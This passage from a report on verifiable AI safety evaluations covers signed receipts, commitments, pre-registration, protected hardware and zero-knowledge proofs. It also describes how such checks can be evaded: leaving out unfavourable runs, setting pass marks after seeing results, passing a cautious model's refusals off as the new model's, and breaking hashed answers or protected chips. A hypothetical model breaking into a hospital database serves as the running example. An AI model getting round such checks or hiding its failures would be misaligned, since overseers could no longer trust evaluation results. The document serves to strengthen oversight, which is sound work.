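Zhang built such a system for people who run agents on their own computers and want a reliable history of what the agents did. Recording an action took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled about 400 actions a second. Recording would therefore add less than a tenth of a second to an attempt with 50 commands, which is negligible compared with the time the model spends thinking. In one test, Zhang changed a stored entry without going through the system, and the entry's inclusion proof correctly failed.

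Two features make the log a poor fit for safety evaluations. First, the agent itself reports the result of each command to the log, as a set of hashes, and the log checks the report's format but not whether it is true. Second, the log leaves out actions that the agent wasn't allowed to take. In Zhang's tests, the system blocked five of 20 actions because they broke the agent's limits, and it logged none of the five. Zhang left them out deliberately and says the system could optionally log refusals. A safety evaluation would need that option, because an attempt to get past a restriction may be the most important thing in the transcript.

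*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that an agent contacts writes the receipt. If an agent asks a bank's server to make a payment, the server signs a statement of what it received and how it responded, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. The company running the agent can't forge the receipt because it doesn't have the bank's key. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

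In most evaluations, the lab owns the services. The hospital database in item 1,207 is a fake on the lab's practice network, so the lab would be signing receipts for itself. But an outside evaluator could host the fake database. Its server would record the model logging in and opening the patient files, so the evaluator would know the attempt was a fail before any grader had read the transcript. The evaluation would then have a receipt holder with its own knowledge of the result, which internal evaluations otherwise lack. The lab could still keep the rest of the transcript private, including the model's reasoning.

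This works only when a failure involves contacting something outside the lab. If the model fails by writing instructions for a weapon, no outside server records it. The evaluator would also have to be sure that the lab had sent all its attempts to the hosted database and hadn't run attempts with unfavourable results on a private copy. Figuera acknowledges similar gaps in Sello. An agent that contacts no services leaves no receipts, and an inclusion proof can't show that the log has returned every receipt it holds. He adds that services have little reason to issue receipts, and he puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A lab and an evaluator could address this lack of incentive by requiring receipts in their contract.

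## What the published records give away and how disputes are settled

If a lab publishes 2,000 commitments, a root and a total, every transcript stays private, but outsiders may still be able to work out some of the verdicts. How much this matters depends on who the outsiders are and what they already know.

### Who must not learn what

In an election, nobody except the voter should be able to find out how she voted. An evaluation involves more parties, and they have different secrets.

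| Who | May learn | Must not learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | Totals and the number of records | Transcripts and test items |
| Rival labs | The same | The harness and the model's reasoning |
| A receipt holder | Her own record | Other people's records |
| The lab | Everything in its own tests | An outside evaluator's secret items |

For the first three, a reasonable definition of privacy is that they learn nothing from the published records that they couldn't work out from the announced totals and what they already knew. Salted commitments meet this standard unless someone breaks the cryptography, but the totals can still reveal a verdict.

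Keeping secrets from the lab is harder because it runs the model. When Trask and colleagues tested a Google model inside protected hardware, they used items from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The evaluators should have been able to inspect all the code that handled those items, but some of it stayed hidden because Google couldn't easily rebuild the model's software from open components. AVERI, the research institute acting as evaluator, knowingly accepted this. Google also provided the cloud computers and the service that vouched for the protected environment. The items probably stayed secret, but the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends.

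Keeping test items secret also makes a result harder to interpret. South and colleagues call scores on a private test "information-free in a vacuum" and suggest publishing separate proofs of facts about the test. For example, a lab might prove how many items cover each subject.

A lab may also find it hard to disclose a transcript without revealing the test item. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) stored only a hash of each secret question, but a check before release still found 5,669 matches with the question text across 198 files, because the model had repeated the questions in its reasoning. Anyone who reads a transcript should therefore have permission to read the test item too.

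### Dangerous answers behind a hash

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed a way to test models for dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers:

1. Several experts write questions on a subject such as bioterrorism, hash their answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. They answer those they can and hash their answers in the same way.
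3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.

Anyone can then ask a model the questions, hash its answers and count the matches. The auditor never sees a readable answer. Changing one character changes the hash, so each question needs a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

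Bricman uses the question itself as the salt, because a secret salt would stop honest testers from checking answers as well as stopping attackers from guessing them. An attacker then can't use one table of hashed guesses for all the questions, but can still guess the answer to one question at a time. The main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. An attacker could still find a yes-or-no answer within two minutes. Trying 5,000 chemical names would take three and a half days on one core, or 50 minutes on 100 cores.

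An attacker can use a language model to shorten the list of guesses. Bricman points out that a model that usually gets a question wrong may get it right once in 100 attempts, and the published hash lets the attacker identify that attempt. He replies that such a model arguably had some of the knowledge already, and that the aim is only to make the attack harder. The first reply is weak, because somebody with 100 candidate answers gains a lot by learning which one is correct. Models have also become much better at guessing since 2023. Hashmarks seems to have had little uptake, and Trask and colleagues chose to hide the questions as well, which is safer.

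Short outputs have the same weakness. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that an inspector can later check what the computers were doing. They estimate that one specialised chip could, within a month, recover any meaningful output of fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words), which is about the length of "I can't help with that."

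Their estimate assumes 200 trillion hashes a second and 1,000 plausible choices for each token, which they describe as a worst case. They add that the attack fails if the hashed data includes timestamps the attacker doesn't know. But a timestamp is a poor substitute for a salt, because a day has only 86.4 million milliseconds. If the attacker knows the date, the same chip could try every possible time to the nearest millisecond in less than a millionth of a second for each guessed text.

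### What totals and dates give away

Even with good salts, outsiders can learn the number of records. A receipt holder whose inclusion proof has 11 hashes can work out that the tree contains between 1,025 and 2,048 records. If the lab also publishes the number in each category, a rival can see which dangers the lab is spending money on. This small disclosure is worth accepting because readers need those numbers to interpret the percentages.

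Dates can reveal more. If the lab tested one item at a time and posted each commitment immediately, outsiders could see how long each attempt took. A refusal takes seconds and a break-in might take an hour, so a long gap would suggest a break-in. The lab can avoid this by giving each receipt to its holder immediately but publishing the list only at the end. Cankaya and colleagues' device releases its hashes on a fixed schedule for a similar reason.

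Identifying details can leak information too. In *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, Kamimura (2026) proposes a log of requests that AI systems receive and refuse. He warns that timestamps reveal patterns of activity, session numbers link requests together, and model identifiers reveal which systems are in use. A lab that put a model's name in a public log could accidentally reveal an unreleased model.

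The most direct leak comes from subtotals. Suppose the lab's system card reports 25 failures on 400 cybersecurity items, and a later paper on the same run leaves out healthcare targets and reports 24 failures on 399 items. Subtraction shows that there was one healthcare item and that the model failed it. Anyone who knows that item 1,207 involved a hospital then knows its verdict, and an attacker learns what to try.

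A grader who has read all but one of the transcripts in a category can do the same calculation with his own verdicts. No calculation is needed if every item in a category passed or every item failed.

An exposed verdict is usually less serious than an exposed vote, because it does harm only if somebody can tell what the item was and use the result. The lab could withhold any subtotal for fewer than, say, ten items, and apply the same minimum to the difference between any two groups. This is easier if the lab chooses the groups before grading starts.

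Adding a small random amount to each total, another common remedy, works poorly with a verifiable tally. The announced total would no longer match the commitments unless the lab also committed to the random amounts, and the lab would have to prove that it hadn't picked favourable ones.

Corrections expose verdicts in the same way. If the lab regrades one record and the failure total falls from 60 to 59, anyone who compares the old and new lists can see which commitment changed and infer that its verdict went from fail to pass. Bricman describes an attacker deliberately using this method on a system that reveals only how many answers are right. The attacker changes one answer and requests the count again. If the count drops, the old answer was correct.

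The lab could hide which record it corrected by replacing all 2,000 commitments, but every holder would then need a new receipt. An honest correction would also be much harder to tell from a rewrite of the results. Letting outsiders see which record changed seems better.

### Receipts that convince other people

A Scantegrity receipt is *non-transferable*, meaning it convinces the voter who saw the code appear but not someone who wants to buy her vote. A *transferable* receipt would convince anyone she showed it to.

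A red-teamer may well want a transferable receipt. If a model broke into a patient database during her session and the lab denies it, she needs evidence that will convince a regulator or a journalist. The usual argument against transferable receipts is that they help people buy votes. That argument is much weaker here, because a lab that wanted to reward testers for reporting passes can already see their verdicts without receipts.

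Labs have a different reason to be wary. A lab can say that an unsigned transcript posted online is made up, but it can't say this about one it has signed. This hardly matters for a jailbreak of a released model, since anybody can try it. But a signature could make a stolen transcript from an unreleased model more valuable to a rival.

Committing to each part of a record separately partly solves the problem, because the red-teamer can then prove what verdict the lab recorded without showing anyone the transcript. The lab could also withhold the transcript's salt from her so that she couldn't prove what the transcript says, but then she couldn't check that the lab had committed to the right one.

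VCT, the conversation system that Xing and colleagues built, lets users share signed excerpts, which are transferable. But the server stores the conversation and has to sign the excerpt, so a lab that knew a red-teamer was about to complain could refuse to sign. She should therefore create the excerpt as soon as the session ends. Excerpts can also be unfair to the lab. She could share the break-in and leave out an earlier message telling the model that the hospital had hired her to test its security. The signatures would still be valid, and a reader could not tell what the missing message said.

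### A dispute over record 1,207

Suppose the red-teamer ran item 1,207 herself and watched the model open the patient files, but the lab recorded a pass. When she complains, the lab says she invented the exchange.

With scratch-off cards, she would have uncovered 3VN, the code for "fail", at the end of the session, but the lab has posted Q8D, the code for "pass". If each character is one of 26 letters or ten digits, somebody who knew only Q8D would have about a one in 47,000 chance of guessing 3VN.

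The code reveals nothing about the exchange, but it proves only that her verdict differed from the one the lab posted. She may have marked a harmless exchange as a failure by mistake, or to embarrass the lab.

A transcript signed by both sides is much better evidence of what happened, and the lab's signature alone would be enough to refute its denial. In *AEX* (2026), a design for hosted-model APIs, the provider signs a link between a commitment to the request and a commitment to the output. The design doesn't prove which model weights produced the output or that there was no hidden prompt, so the lab could admit the exchange and still dispute how the output was produced.

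The drawback of a signed transcript is that she has to show it to everyone she wants to convince. In this case, they would all see how to break into a hospital database, and they would still have to decide for themselves whether the verdict should have been a fail.

She and the lab could instead open the record to an arbiter they both accept. The arbiter recomputes the commitments, compares the lab's transcript with hers and publishes only a ruling. If the transcripts match, the only remaining question is whether a pass was the right verdict. If they differ and neither is signed, the arbiter may be unable to tell which is genuine.

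The best way to settle a dispute is probably to give the signed transcript to an arbiter. The signatures show what the model did, the arbiter judges whether it was a failure, and nobody else has to read the transcript. The parties should choose the arbiter before the evaluation starts, when neither side knows which of them will need one. They should also agree that the lab loses the dispute if it refuses to open the record.

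Cankaya and colleagues' design, which nobody has built yet, would expose even less. An inspector picks hashes to challenge, and the company sends the underlying data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspector. A lab could similarly run a grading program on the transcript inside a sealed computer and release only the verdict. But both sides would have to accept the program's verdict, and a grading program may have caused the dispute.

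### False accusations

A red-teamer can't invent an exchange without forging the lab's signature, so most false accusations would be about verdicts. Honest graders disagree about borderline cases, and a hostile red-teamer could challenge every pass she was given. The arbiter should publish separate counts of altered records and disputed verdicts, because disputed verdicts, unlike altered records, usually aren't evidence of fraud.

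Someone might also file a complaint to see hazardous text. The lab can prevent this by letting people dispute only their own records, whose contents they have already seen. Limiting the number of complaints per person would keep a tester from overloading the arbiter, but the limit should be high enough for a tester who finds many altered records.

### Records deleted for legal reasons

A lab may have to delete a transcript because it contains personal data or material that is illegal to keep. If the lab deletes the text and its salt but leaves the commitment in place, the Merkle tree stays intact and every other inclusion proof still works. Without the salt, nobody can use the commitment to test guesses about the deleted text. The lab can usually keep the verdict and its separate salt, so the tally can still be checked.

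Kamimura recommends a similar method called crypto-shredding, in which the operator encrypts personal data and destroys the key when it has to delete the data. But his log uses a plain hash of each prompt, with no secret salt, so anyone who already had the prompt could confirm that it was in the log, even after the operator had destroyed everything else. He suggests limiting access to the log and how long the operator keeps it, though a salt would give stronger protection. His proposal is an individual draft, and he knows of no outside implementations.

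Publicly marking a deletion can draw attention to the deleted material. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of LAION-5B, a public dataset of web addresses for images. If its maintainers removed the addresses of harmful images, anyone could find those images by comparing the old and new versions. A list of salted commitments is much safer, because a deletion mark shows only that, for example, record 1,207 is gone. Removing records silently would make it harder for outsiders to notice when a lab was hiding something.

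A dishonest lab could still use privacy law as an excuse to delete the transcripts of its 40 altered records. An auditor who treated every missing record as altered would catch this, but would also punish labs for obeying the law. A fairer rule would let the arbiter see each deletion request and, where the law allows, read the record before the lab deletes it.

Readers can also allow for deletions themselves by counting every deleted pass as a failure. If the lab reports 20 failures in 2,000 records and has deleted five passes, the failure rate is between 1% and 1.25%. If it has deleted 40, the upper limit is 3%, the true rate the lab was trying to hide.

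## Runs left out and pass marks chosen afterwards

A lab can also improve its reported result without changing or deleting any records. It can run the test several times, commit honestly to every run, and publish only the one with the best result. Every receipt for that run will be valid, because an inclusion proof ties a record to one published root and doesn't show how many other roots the lab has not published.

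### Twenty runs and one clean result

Suppose the lab uses a shorter test of 100 items and wants to report no failures at all. The model still fails 3% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean run is

0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%

If the lab runs the test 20 times, the chance that at least one run is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.97^100)^20 ≈ 62%

The 20 runs add up to 2,000 attempts with about 60 failures, the same as in the longer test. This time the lab has left out 19 runs instead of altering 40 verdicts, and an auditor who opened all 100 published records would find nothing wrong with them.

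A run of 100 trials with no failures normally lets a reader conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. If the reader knew that this was the best of 20 such runs, they could only conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below about 5.8%.

The 4.8% assumes that the model is equally likely to fail every item. If some items in a fixed set are harder than others, a clean run is less likely for the same average failure rate. If the model fails each of ten items 30% of the time and never fails the other 90, the chance of a clean run is 2.8%, and the chance of at least one in 20 runs is 44%. If it fails the same three items every time, repeating the run will never produce a clean one, and the lab would have to draw new items for each run.

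A long test is much harder to pass by luck. With 2,000 items, the best of 20 runs would typically have about 46 failures, or 2.3%, and the chance of any one run having 20 or fewer is about one in a billion. The lab would have a better chance of passing if it changed the settings between runs. *Evaluation Cards*, which collects published results from many sources, includes three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the same mathematics test. The scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, probably because the organisations had set up the test differently.

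A lab needs the fewest attempts to get a clean result if it repeats only the items that the model failed. In the 100-item test, that means about three retries. If each retry has the same 3% chance of failing, the lab has a 91% chance of a clean result after about 103 attempts in total. The lab might not think of this as cheating, since evaluation software often retries an item after a network error.

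### Counting runs as officials count ballots

Scantegrity guards against lost or added ballots by accounting for those that voters cast, audited and spoiled. An evaluation could have similar accounts:

| Election | Evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Numbered ballots | Planned runs, numbered before they start |
| Ballots cast | Finished runs, with their results |
| Ballots audited | Trial runs, labelled as trials in advance |
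| Ballots spoiled | Runs that stopped early, with the reason and the partial results |
| Voters who turned up | Attempts counted from computing or access logs |

Before starting each run, the lab would record its number, its purpose and a commitment to its settings in a public log. Afterwards it would add the outcome and the root of the run's Merkle tree. If the lab published run 14 as its result, anyone could see that there were 19 others and ask what had happened to them.

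Some of this is already standard advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises them to record which settings they tried and discarded, and to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. But the labels and records stay with the evaluator. The guidance also leaves out tests of safeguards and only partly covers tests of AI agents, so a test like item 1,207, where a model breaks into a database, is mostly outside its scope.

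Repeated runs in a register aren't suspicious in themselves. The network advises evaluators to alternate between small debugging runs and larger ones until everything works, so an honest evaluation could easily have 20 entries. But the lab has to label each run as debugging or a final test before it starts, or it could relabel every disappointing final test as debugging.

Readers should also count an unfinished run as a failed one unless somebody outside the lab has confirmed that a technical fault stopped it. Otherwise, a lab could watch each run, stop it at the first failure and blame a crash. Cheating this way would also take fewer attempts. At a 3% failure rate, 20 runs of 100 attempts each would take about 635 attempts in total instead of 2,000.

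### Where the accounts don't balance

A register lists only the runs the lab chose to enter, so the last row of the table matters most. Observers can count voters at a polling place, but in an internal evaluation the lab owns the logs that would reveal a missing run. A cloud company that rents computers to the lab could provide an independent count, but it would mostly see how much computing the lab used, not what the lab used it for.

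The count would also have to be very precise. If a model handles millions of requests a day, 1,900 unregistered attempts would be hard to find. Three retries of failed items would be almost impossible to spot, even in a log that covered only the evaluation. The register therefore needs to number every attempt as well as every run.

A lab could also rehearse without running the registered test. It could try 20 versions of the model on similar items, then register a single run for the version that did best. Some of this is ordinary development, because labs are supposed to look for safer versions. The official result is still fair if the final items are new to the lab and it runs them only once.

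An outside evaluator who keeps the items secret and sends them to the model herself knows how many prompts she sent, so the lab can't hide a run from her. The lab could still secretly generate two answers to each prompt and return the safer one, but it would have to build a system to do that, whereas leaving a run out of a report takes no work.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popularity. Users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, and AI companies advertise high scores.

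Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. They sampled votes between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, all in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. They found no private versions from academic labs.

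The advantage comes from taking the highest of several noisy scores. If a company tests N versions and their measured scores are s(1) to s(N), it publishes the largest. For two or more equally good versions,

E[max(s(1), …, s(N))] > E[s(k)]

where E is the average over many repetitions and s(k) is the score of any one version. The published score is therefore too high on average, even if every vote is genuine.

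Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names, without telling the Arena's organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or labs ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the gap could easily have been due to chance, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

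If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so a company could gain more, although some of the gain would be genuine improvement. The paper's simulation is an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, because the paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

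Most of the paper's authors have no reason to be neutral about Meta. They disclose that the lead author and several others work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models in the Arena. They also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so their evidence shows that Meta had 27 chances to pick a favourable score, but not how much it gained from them.

Another, simpler problem was that Meta's launch announcement in April 2025 quoted an Arena score for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which wasn't the version it released for download. Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena didn't guarantee that a ranked model was the one available to the public. A complete register of runs wouldn't have fixed this, because the score was real but belonged to a different model.

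"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The first rule matters more, because the second still lets a company try three versions this month and three more the next. Three runs of the 100-item test would give a lab only a 14% chance of a clean result, but more runs would raise that chance. The Arena could easily enforce both rules because the tests take place on its own website, so it has an independent count of them, which internal evaluations lack.

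Since then, official guidance has focused more on what evaluators do before they see a result. The US standards agency published draft voluntary guidance on automated tests in January 2026, and the international network published its own voluntary guidance in July.

### Choosing the pass mark in advance

A lab that publishes every run can still decide afterwards what counts as passing. Suppose a model fails 60 of 2,000 attempts, and 25 of those failures came from 400 cybersecurity items. The overall failure rate is 3%, but the rate for cybersecurity is 6.25%. With a pass mark of 5%, the model passes if the mark applies to the total and fails if it applies to each subject. A lab that sees the results first can choose the rule that lets the model pass without falsifying any records.

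Pre-registration prevents this by fixing the plan before anyone knows the results. A useful plan names the model version, the test items, the number of runs, the grading method and the pass mark. It also covers cases such as an item timing out or two graders disagreeing. The lab can keep the plan private until the results are ready if it publishes a salted commitment and has it timestamped.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls pre-registration best practice. It recommends a demanding version, in which evaluators approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model for testing.

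Evaluators still need to experiment, because a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. The network therefore splits the items into three groups. Evaluators explore with two to five items, adjust their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and save the remaining 20–30% for the final result. This stops them from tuning the test on the same items they report results for.

For rare failures, though, the split can leave too few items for the final test. If a lab kept 25 of its 100 items for that test, a model with a 3% failure rate would have a 47% chance of showing no failures on the first try. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a safety test would probably need a much larger final group.

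Plans also change for good reasons. PREP-Eval, a protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations, includes a final report in which evaluators explain every departure from the plan. If the registrations are public, a plan with no final report suggests that someone ran the test and withheld a result they didn't like.

### PRML

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a file format for registering a pass mark. Its developer, the founder of a small Estonian company called Falsify, describes it in an appeal for donations on the funding website Manifund. Before the run, the evaluator fills in nine fields, including the metric, the pass mark, the dataset and the random seed. Software hashes the file with SHA-256, and an independent service timestamps the hash. The evaluator can also put the hash in a public log. After the run, anyone with the file can use a checking program that returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

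Falsify's documentation for the software explains that the PRML timestamp shows the file existed by a certain time, but not that the run came later. A lab could run the test on Monday, see three failures in 100, register a pass mark of 5% on Tuesday and publish Monday's results on Wednesday. The developer says that PRML doesn't prove a result is correct, only that "the bar was locked first", but even that is slightly too strong.

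The developer calls the missing link between the plan and the run the main remaining technical gap, and wants $13,000 to close it. Falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes an add-on that partly closes the gap. After a run, the add-on compares the plan with the log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. But a lab with 20 logs could choose to check only the clean one.

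In the receipt scheme for the 2,000 records, the lab could include the plan's hash in each record's identifying details. This would show that the lab committed to the records after the plan existed, because it couldn't have known the hash earlier. The lab could still copy an old transcript into a new record, but an outside evaluator could make that harder by releasing the test items only after the lab had registered its plan.

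The lab could also register several plans. It might timestamp five files with pass marks from 1% to 5%, run the test, and then show only the file with the strictest mark the model met. The timestamp would be genuine, and a timestamp service doesn't have to publish a list of everything it has signed. Plans therefore need a numbered public register for the same reason runs do.

PRML's software has had little outside scrutiny. Its four versions, each in a different programming language, are supposed to produce identical files, and the developer reports more than 600 tests. But according to Manifund's *independent cryptographic review of prml*, a separate funding request, the same person wrote the specification and all four versions, so their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if different people had written them. The proposed reviewers would be asked, among other things,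 whether somebody could open a single commitment as two different sets of criteria, which would defeat the purpose of the format.

The developer has followed their own rules. In May 2026 they used PRML to register a prediction that three independent contributors would join the project within two weeks, and they later reported in *Lock #2* (sk8ordie84, 2026) that nobody had. By late August the project had no outside funding and no completed paid trial. The developer has promised to stop active development if no organisation requires, integrates or pays for PRML by 1 February 2027.

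### How rare is pre-registration?

The developer is asking for up to $25,000 and looking for customers, so it has an interest in showing that pre-registration is rare. The funding page cites three pieces of evidence for the need.

*Evaluation Cards* reports that its database's field for a link to a pre-registration was filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. This shows that the database contained no such links, but not that nobody had pre-registered anything. The database fills most of its entries automatically from published sources, and it was designed to leave plans made before a run to other systems. Its field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was also filled in for 0.0%, although many benchmarks are certainly maintained.

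The developer read all 29 published case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government-backed programme for testing AI products, and could work out the rule for passing in only three. This is one person's count, and it is little evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models, because the programme focuses on applications and not on the models underneath them, according to the OECD. The AI Verify Foundation, which helps run the programme, says that participants produce a case study or report and don't receive regulatory approval. A company might well have had a pass mark that it didn't publish.

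The developer also says that the US draft from January 2026 compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, confirms that the draft exists and that the agency took comments until 31 March, but doesn't mention pre-registration. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft tells evaluators to start by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. That is close to pre-registration, but a document kept in the evaluator's own files doesn't prove to anyone else when it was written.

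All three are consistent with the developer's view that few evaluators can prove when they chose their criteria, but none measures how often AI labs change a pass mark after seeing the results.

### When an outside firm already has the plan

The developer says the best objection so far came from an assurance firm. The firm already works from a managed assessment plan, which fixes the criteria before testing starts, so it saw little need for another layer of proof.

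For a test that an outside firm designs and runs, this seems mostly right. The firm has its own copy of the plan, so the client can't change it unnoticed. A client who trusts the firm to run the test honestly can presumably trust it to keep to the original pass mark. A timestamped hash would still help a regulator or a member of the public who didn't trust the firm, particularly since the client is paying it. It would also settle an argument about which of several drafts was final. These benefits are modest, but a hash and a timestamp take almost no effort to produce.

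The objection is much weaker for internal evaluations, where the lab writes the plan, runs the test and keeps the only records of both. A manager who moves the pass mark from 2% to 5% after seeing a 3% failure rate has no outside firm to contradict them. A public commitment to the plan would expose the change. Outsiders would still need someone independent to count the runs to find out whether the lab had run the test 20 times first.

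## Showing that a transcript came from the named model

A lab could register its plan, run the test once and commit to every record, and the transcripts could still come from the wrong model. Suppose the lab gives item 1,207 to an older, more cautious model, gets a refusal, and files it under the new model's name. The commitment only prevents later changes to the record, so it would not reveal that the lab had entered the wrong model name or made up the refusal.

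Neither an auditor who opens the record nor a red-teamer with her own copy of the exchange can tell which model wrote the answer.

### One name, several models

A model's name doesn't specify exactly what is running, even when nobody is cheating. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a customer might be getting: a smaller model when demand is high, a copy with its numbers rounded more coarsely to save memory (quantisation), a cheaper system prompt, a smaller reasoning budget, or a stored answer to somebody else's question. Song is worried about providers who want to save money, but a lab that wants a good safety result has other options, such as a system prompt that tells the model to stay away from hospitals.

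A more exact label is a hash of the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. This would have helped when Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score that belonged to an experimental version. Maverick's weights are public, so if Meta had published the hash of the version on the Arena, anyone could have hashed the download and seen that the two hashes differed.

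A hash of the weights changes completely if the lab changes a single weight, so it doesn't show whether the change was a small fix or months of retraining. After every update, the lab would have to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applied. The hash also leaves out the system prompt and the settings. Song's proposed identifier covers the weights, the system prompt, the settings, the number format and the rule for choosing each word.

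If the weights are secret, however, the hash is just one more thing that the lab types into the record. Something has to tie it to the transcript. The main methods differ in what they show and in what outsiders have to trust:

| Method | What it shows | What outsiders have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted execution environment | This program ran this test on these weights | The chip's maker and whoever can get at the machine |
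| Zero-knowledge proof | These weights turn this input into this output | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Re-running a sample | These weights could have produced this text | Whoever does the re-run |

### Running the test in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can sign a statement of which program it ran. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that the signing key is unique to the chip.

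Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design a safety test for a lab and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test items.
2. The protected environment starts up from a published program and creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs the hash of the program together with the public key.
3. The lab checks the signature, encrypts its model so that only the environment can read it, and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test code and items.
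4. The environment decrypts everything, hashes the model and the test, and runs the test in a sealed-off compartment so that faulty or malicious code can't interfere with the rest.
5. The environment produces one overall result. The chip signs it together with the two hashes, and the signed result goes into a public log.

Customers can then check that they are using the model that was tested. A second environment loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log, and shuts down if they differ. Otherwise, it signs each answer. For this to work, the lab would have to serve its customers from protected hardware, which is a much bigger commitment than running one test there.

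The design gives an internal evaluation evidence that the lab can't edit, which it would otherwise lack. In the published version, the environment signs only the total, so nobody could check record 1,207 on its own. But the environment could also build the Merkle tree and sign the root, which would stop the lab from replacing a break-in with a refusal before committing. An auditor who reads a sample of records can't detect that fraud.

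Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, quantised to 4 bits per weight, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. One consisted of multiple-choice questions, one of articles to summarise, and one of user messages that might provoke toxic replies. They ran the same prompts without protection for comparison:

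| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary processor, protected | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary processor, same hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

The test cost 2.2 times as much on the protected processor as on an unprotected one with the same number of cores. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the protected run cost about 48 times as much as a run on a GPU. They give the ratio as 21.7, but that seems to be for the unprotected processor. If the 2,000 records in the running example averaged 4,096 tokens each, one protected machine would process them for only about $475, but it would take 52 days.

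The protected copy also did worse on the multiple-choice questions, answering 51.4% correctly, against 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU. The toxicity results were almost the same, at 12 replies out of 500 against 13. The environment can do the quantising itself and sign a statement linking the copy to the original. The statement proves where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original. The 7.5-point difference on the multiple-choice questions suggests that a lab should check this.

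Most of the slowness comes from running the model without a GPU. Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, now have protected modes, and Schnabl and colleagues expected these could reduce the overhead to about five times. They warned that protection didn't yet extend across several GPUs, which large models need. Trask and colleagues' trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite shows that protected hardware can now run a commercial model, though not one of the largest.

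The signature can be trusted only if the chip is secure. Schnabl and colleagues cite three published attacks on hardware of this kind. CipherLeaks (2021) broke encryption on AMD's protected machines by observing how their encrypted memory changed. Heckler (2024) got into protected machines by sending them malicious interrupts, the signals that tell a processor to stop and deal with something else. BadRAM (2025) made two memory addresses point to the same place. Because the signed statement includes the software version, outsiders can reject versions with known flaws. But this doesn't restore trust in results the chip signed before the flaw was known.

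According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a post on a technology company's blog, the protection that Nvidia declares for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A bank that rents protected machines from a cloud company may accept that risk. The risk is greater in a safety evaluation, because the organisation that outsiders doubt may own the building and have unlimited time with the machine. It would be better to run the test in somebody else's data centre.

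The lab and the auditor could also repeat the test on chips from different makers, so that anyone faking the result would have to break the security of every chip. But each extra chip would hold a copy of the model and the test items, so an attacker could steal both by breaking any one chip.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The lab publishes a commitment to its weights, W. For a test item x, it then publishes the model's output with a proof that the committed weights turn x into that output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

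South and colleagues showed in 2024 that a lab could also keep the outputs private and prove only the score. For a test with N items, it would publish

error = (1/N) × Σ |y(i) − f(x(i), W)|

where y(i) is the right answer to item i and f(x(i), W) is the model's answer. If all answers are 0 or 1, this is the share that the model got wrong. A single proof covers the N runs of the model and the sum. Safety tests are harder to fit into this form because somebody has to judge a piece of text. If the grader is a language model, the lab can prove its verdicts in the same way, but that means proving a second model's work as well.

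In 2024 the method was far too slow for any useful language model. South and colleagues tested it on a tiny one with 250,000 weights. Proving one token took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key.

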